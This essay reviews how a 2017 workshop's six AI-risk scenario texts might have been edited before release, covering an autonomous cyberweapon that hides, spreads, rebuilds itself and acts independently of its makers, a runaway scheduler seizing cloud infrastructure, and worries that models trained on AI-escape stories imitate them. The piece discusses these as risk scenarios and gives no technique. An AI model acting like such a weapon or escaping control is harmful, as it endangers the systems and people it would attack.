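In the democracy text, contributors from Arizona State University wrote that data-driven persuasion had "reportedly played a role" in the outcome of recent American presidential elections. Political scientists would have wanted much better evidence for this claim. If it had appeared in a published report, journalists could easily have presented it as a finding by 40 experts, though it was only background for a discussion.

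The war text contains no technical secrets, but it credits Elon Musk, who did not attend. A newspaper would almost certainly have put his name in the headline. He and the other contributors should have had the chance to see the final wording or remove their names.

The cybersecurity text is the hardest case. It describes a weapon that can hide, spread, rebuild itself and choose when to act. It doesn't explain how to achieve these aims, and a capable attacker in 2017 would have learned little from them. But it collected them in one place, and people from DARPA and other serious institutions had endorsed them as worth worrying about. Cutting a paragraph or two would have been reasonable then, though it would achieve nothing now that the text is public. The organisers should still have kept the part about the weapon having little contact with its makers, so that readers could check the blue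 team's defence against it.

Cutting material from the text would also have done little good unless participants were careful in interviews. Within days of the workshop, Bloomberg published the red team's idea for hiding an attack.

The text on goals and side effects uses Amazon Web Services as an example of a system that a runaway scheduler might take over. An invented company would work just as well and would make legal review unnecessary. Some AI researchers now also worry that language models trained on stories about AI systems escaping control may imitate those systems. So many such stories are already online that publishing this one would make hardly any difference.

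The healthcare story is probably the easiest of the six to present as a secret plan, though it would be no use to an attacker. A named federal department supports a device that monitors patients, the law forbids anyone to obstruct its access to data, and by 2050 there are fewer disabled people than expected. Someone could post those passages with the participant list and leave out the rest. Removing the department's name and replacing the years with relative dates, such as "after about ten years", would make this harder without weakening the story. A disability group might also have asked why the contributors treated the missing people as a puzzling trend near the end, when many readers would consider their absence the disaster.

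With these changes, the organisers could have published at least five of the texts on Monday 27 February, the day after the workshop, and the results on 26 May. If the security reviewers had wanted more time, the organisers could have held back the cybersecurity text and its results, and announced a publication date for those as well.
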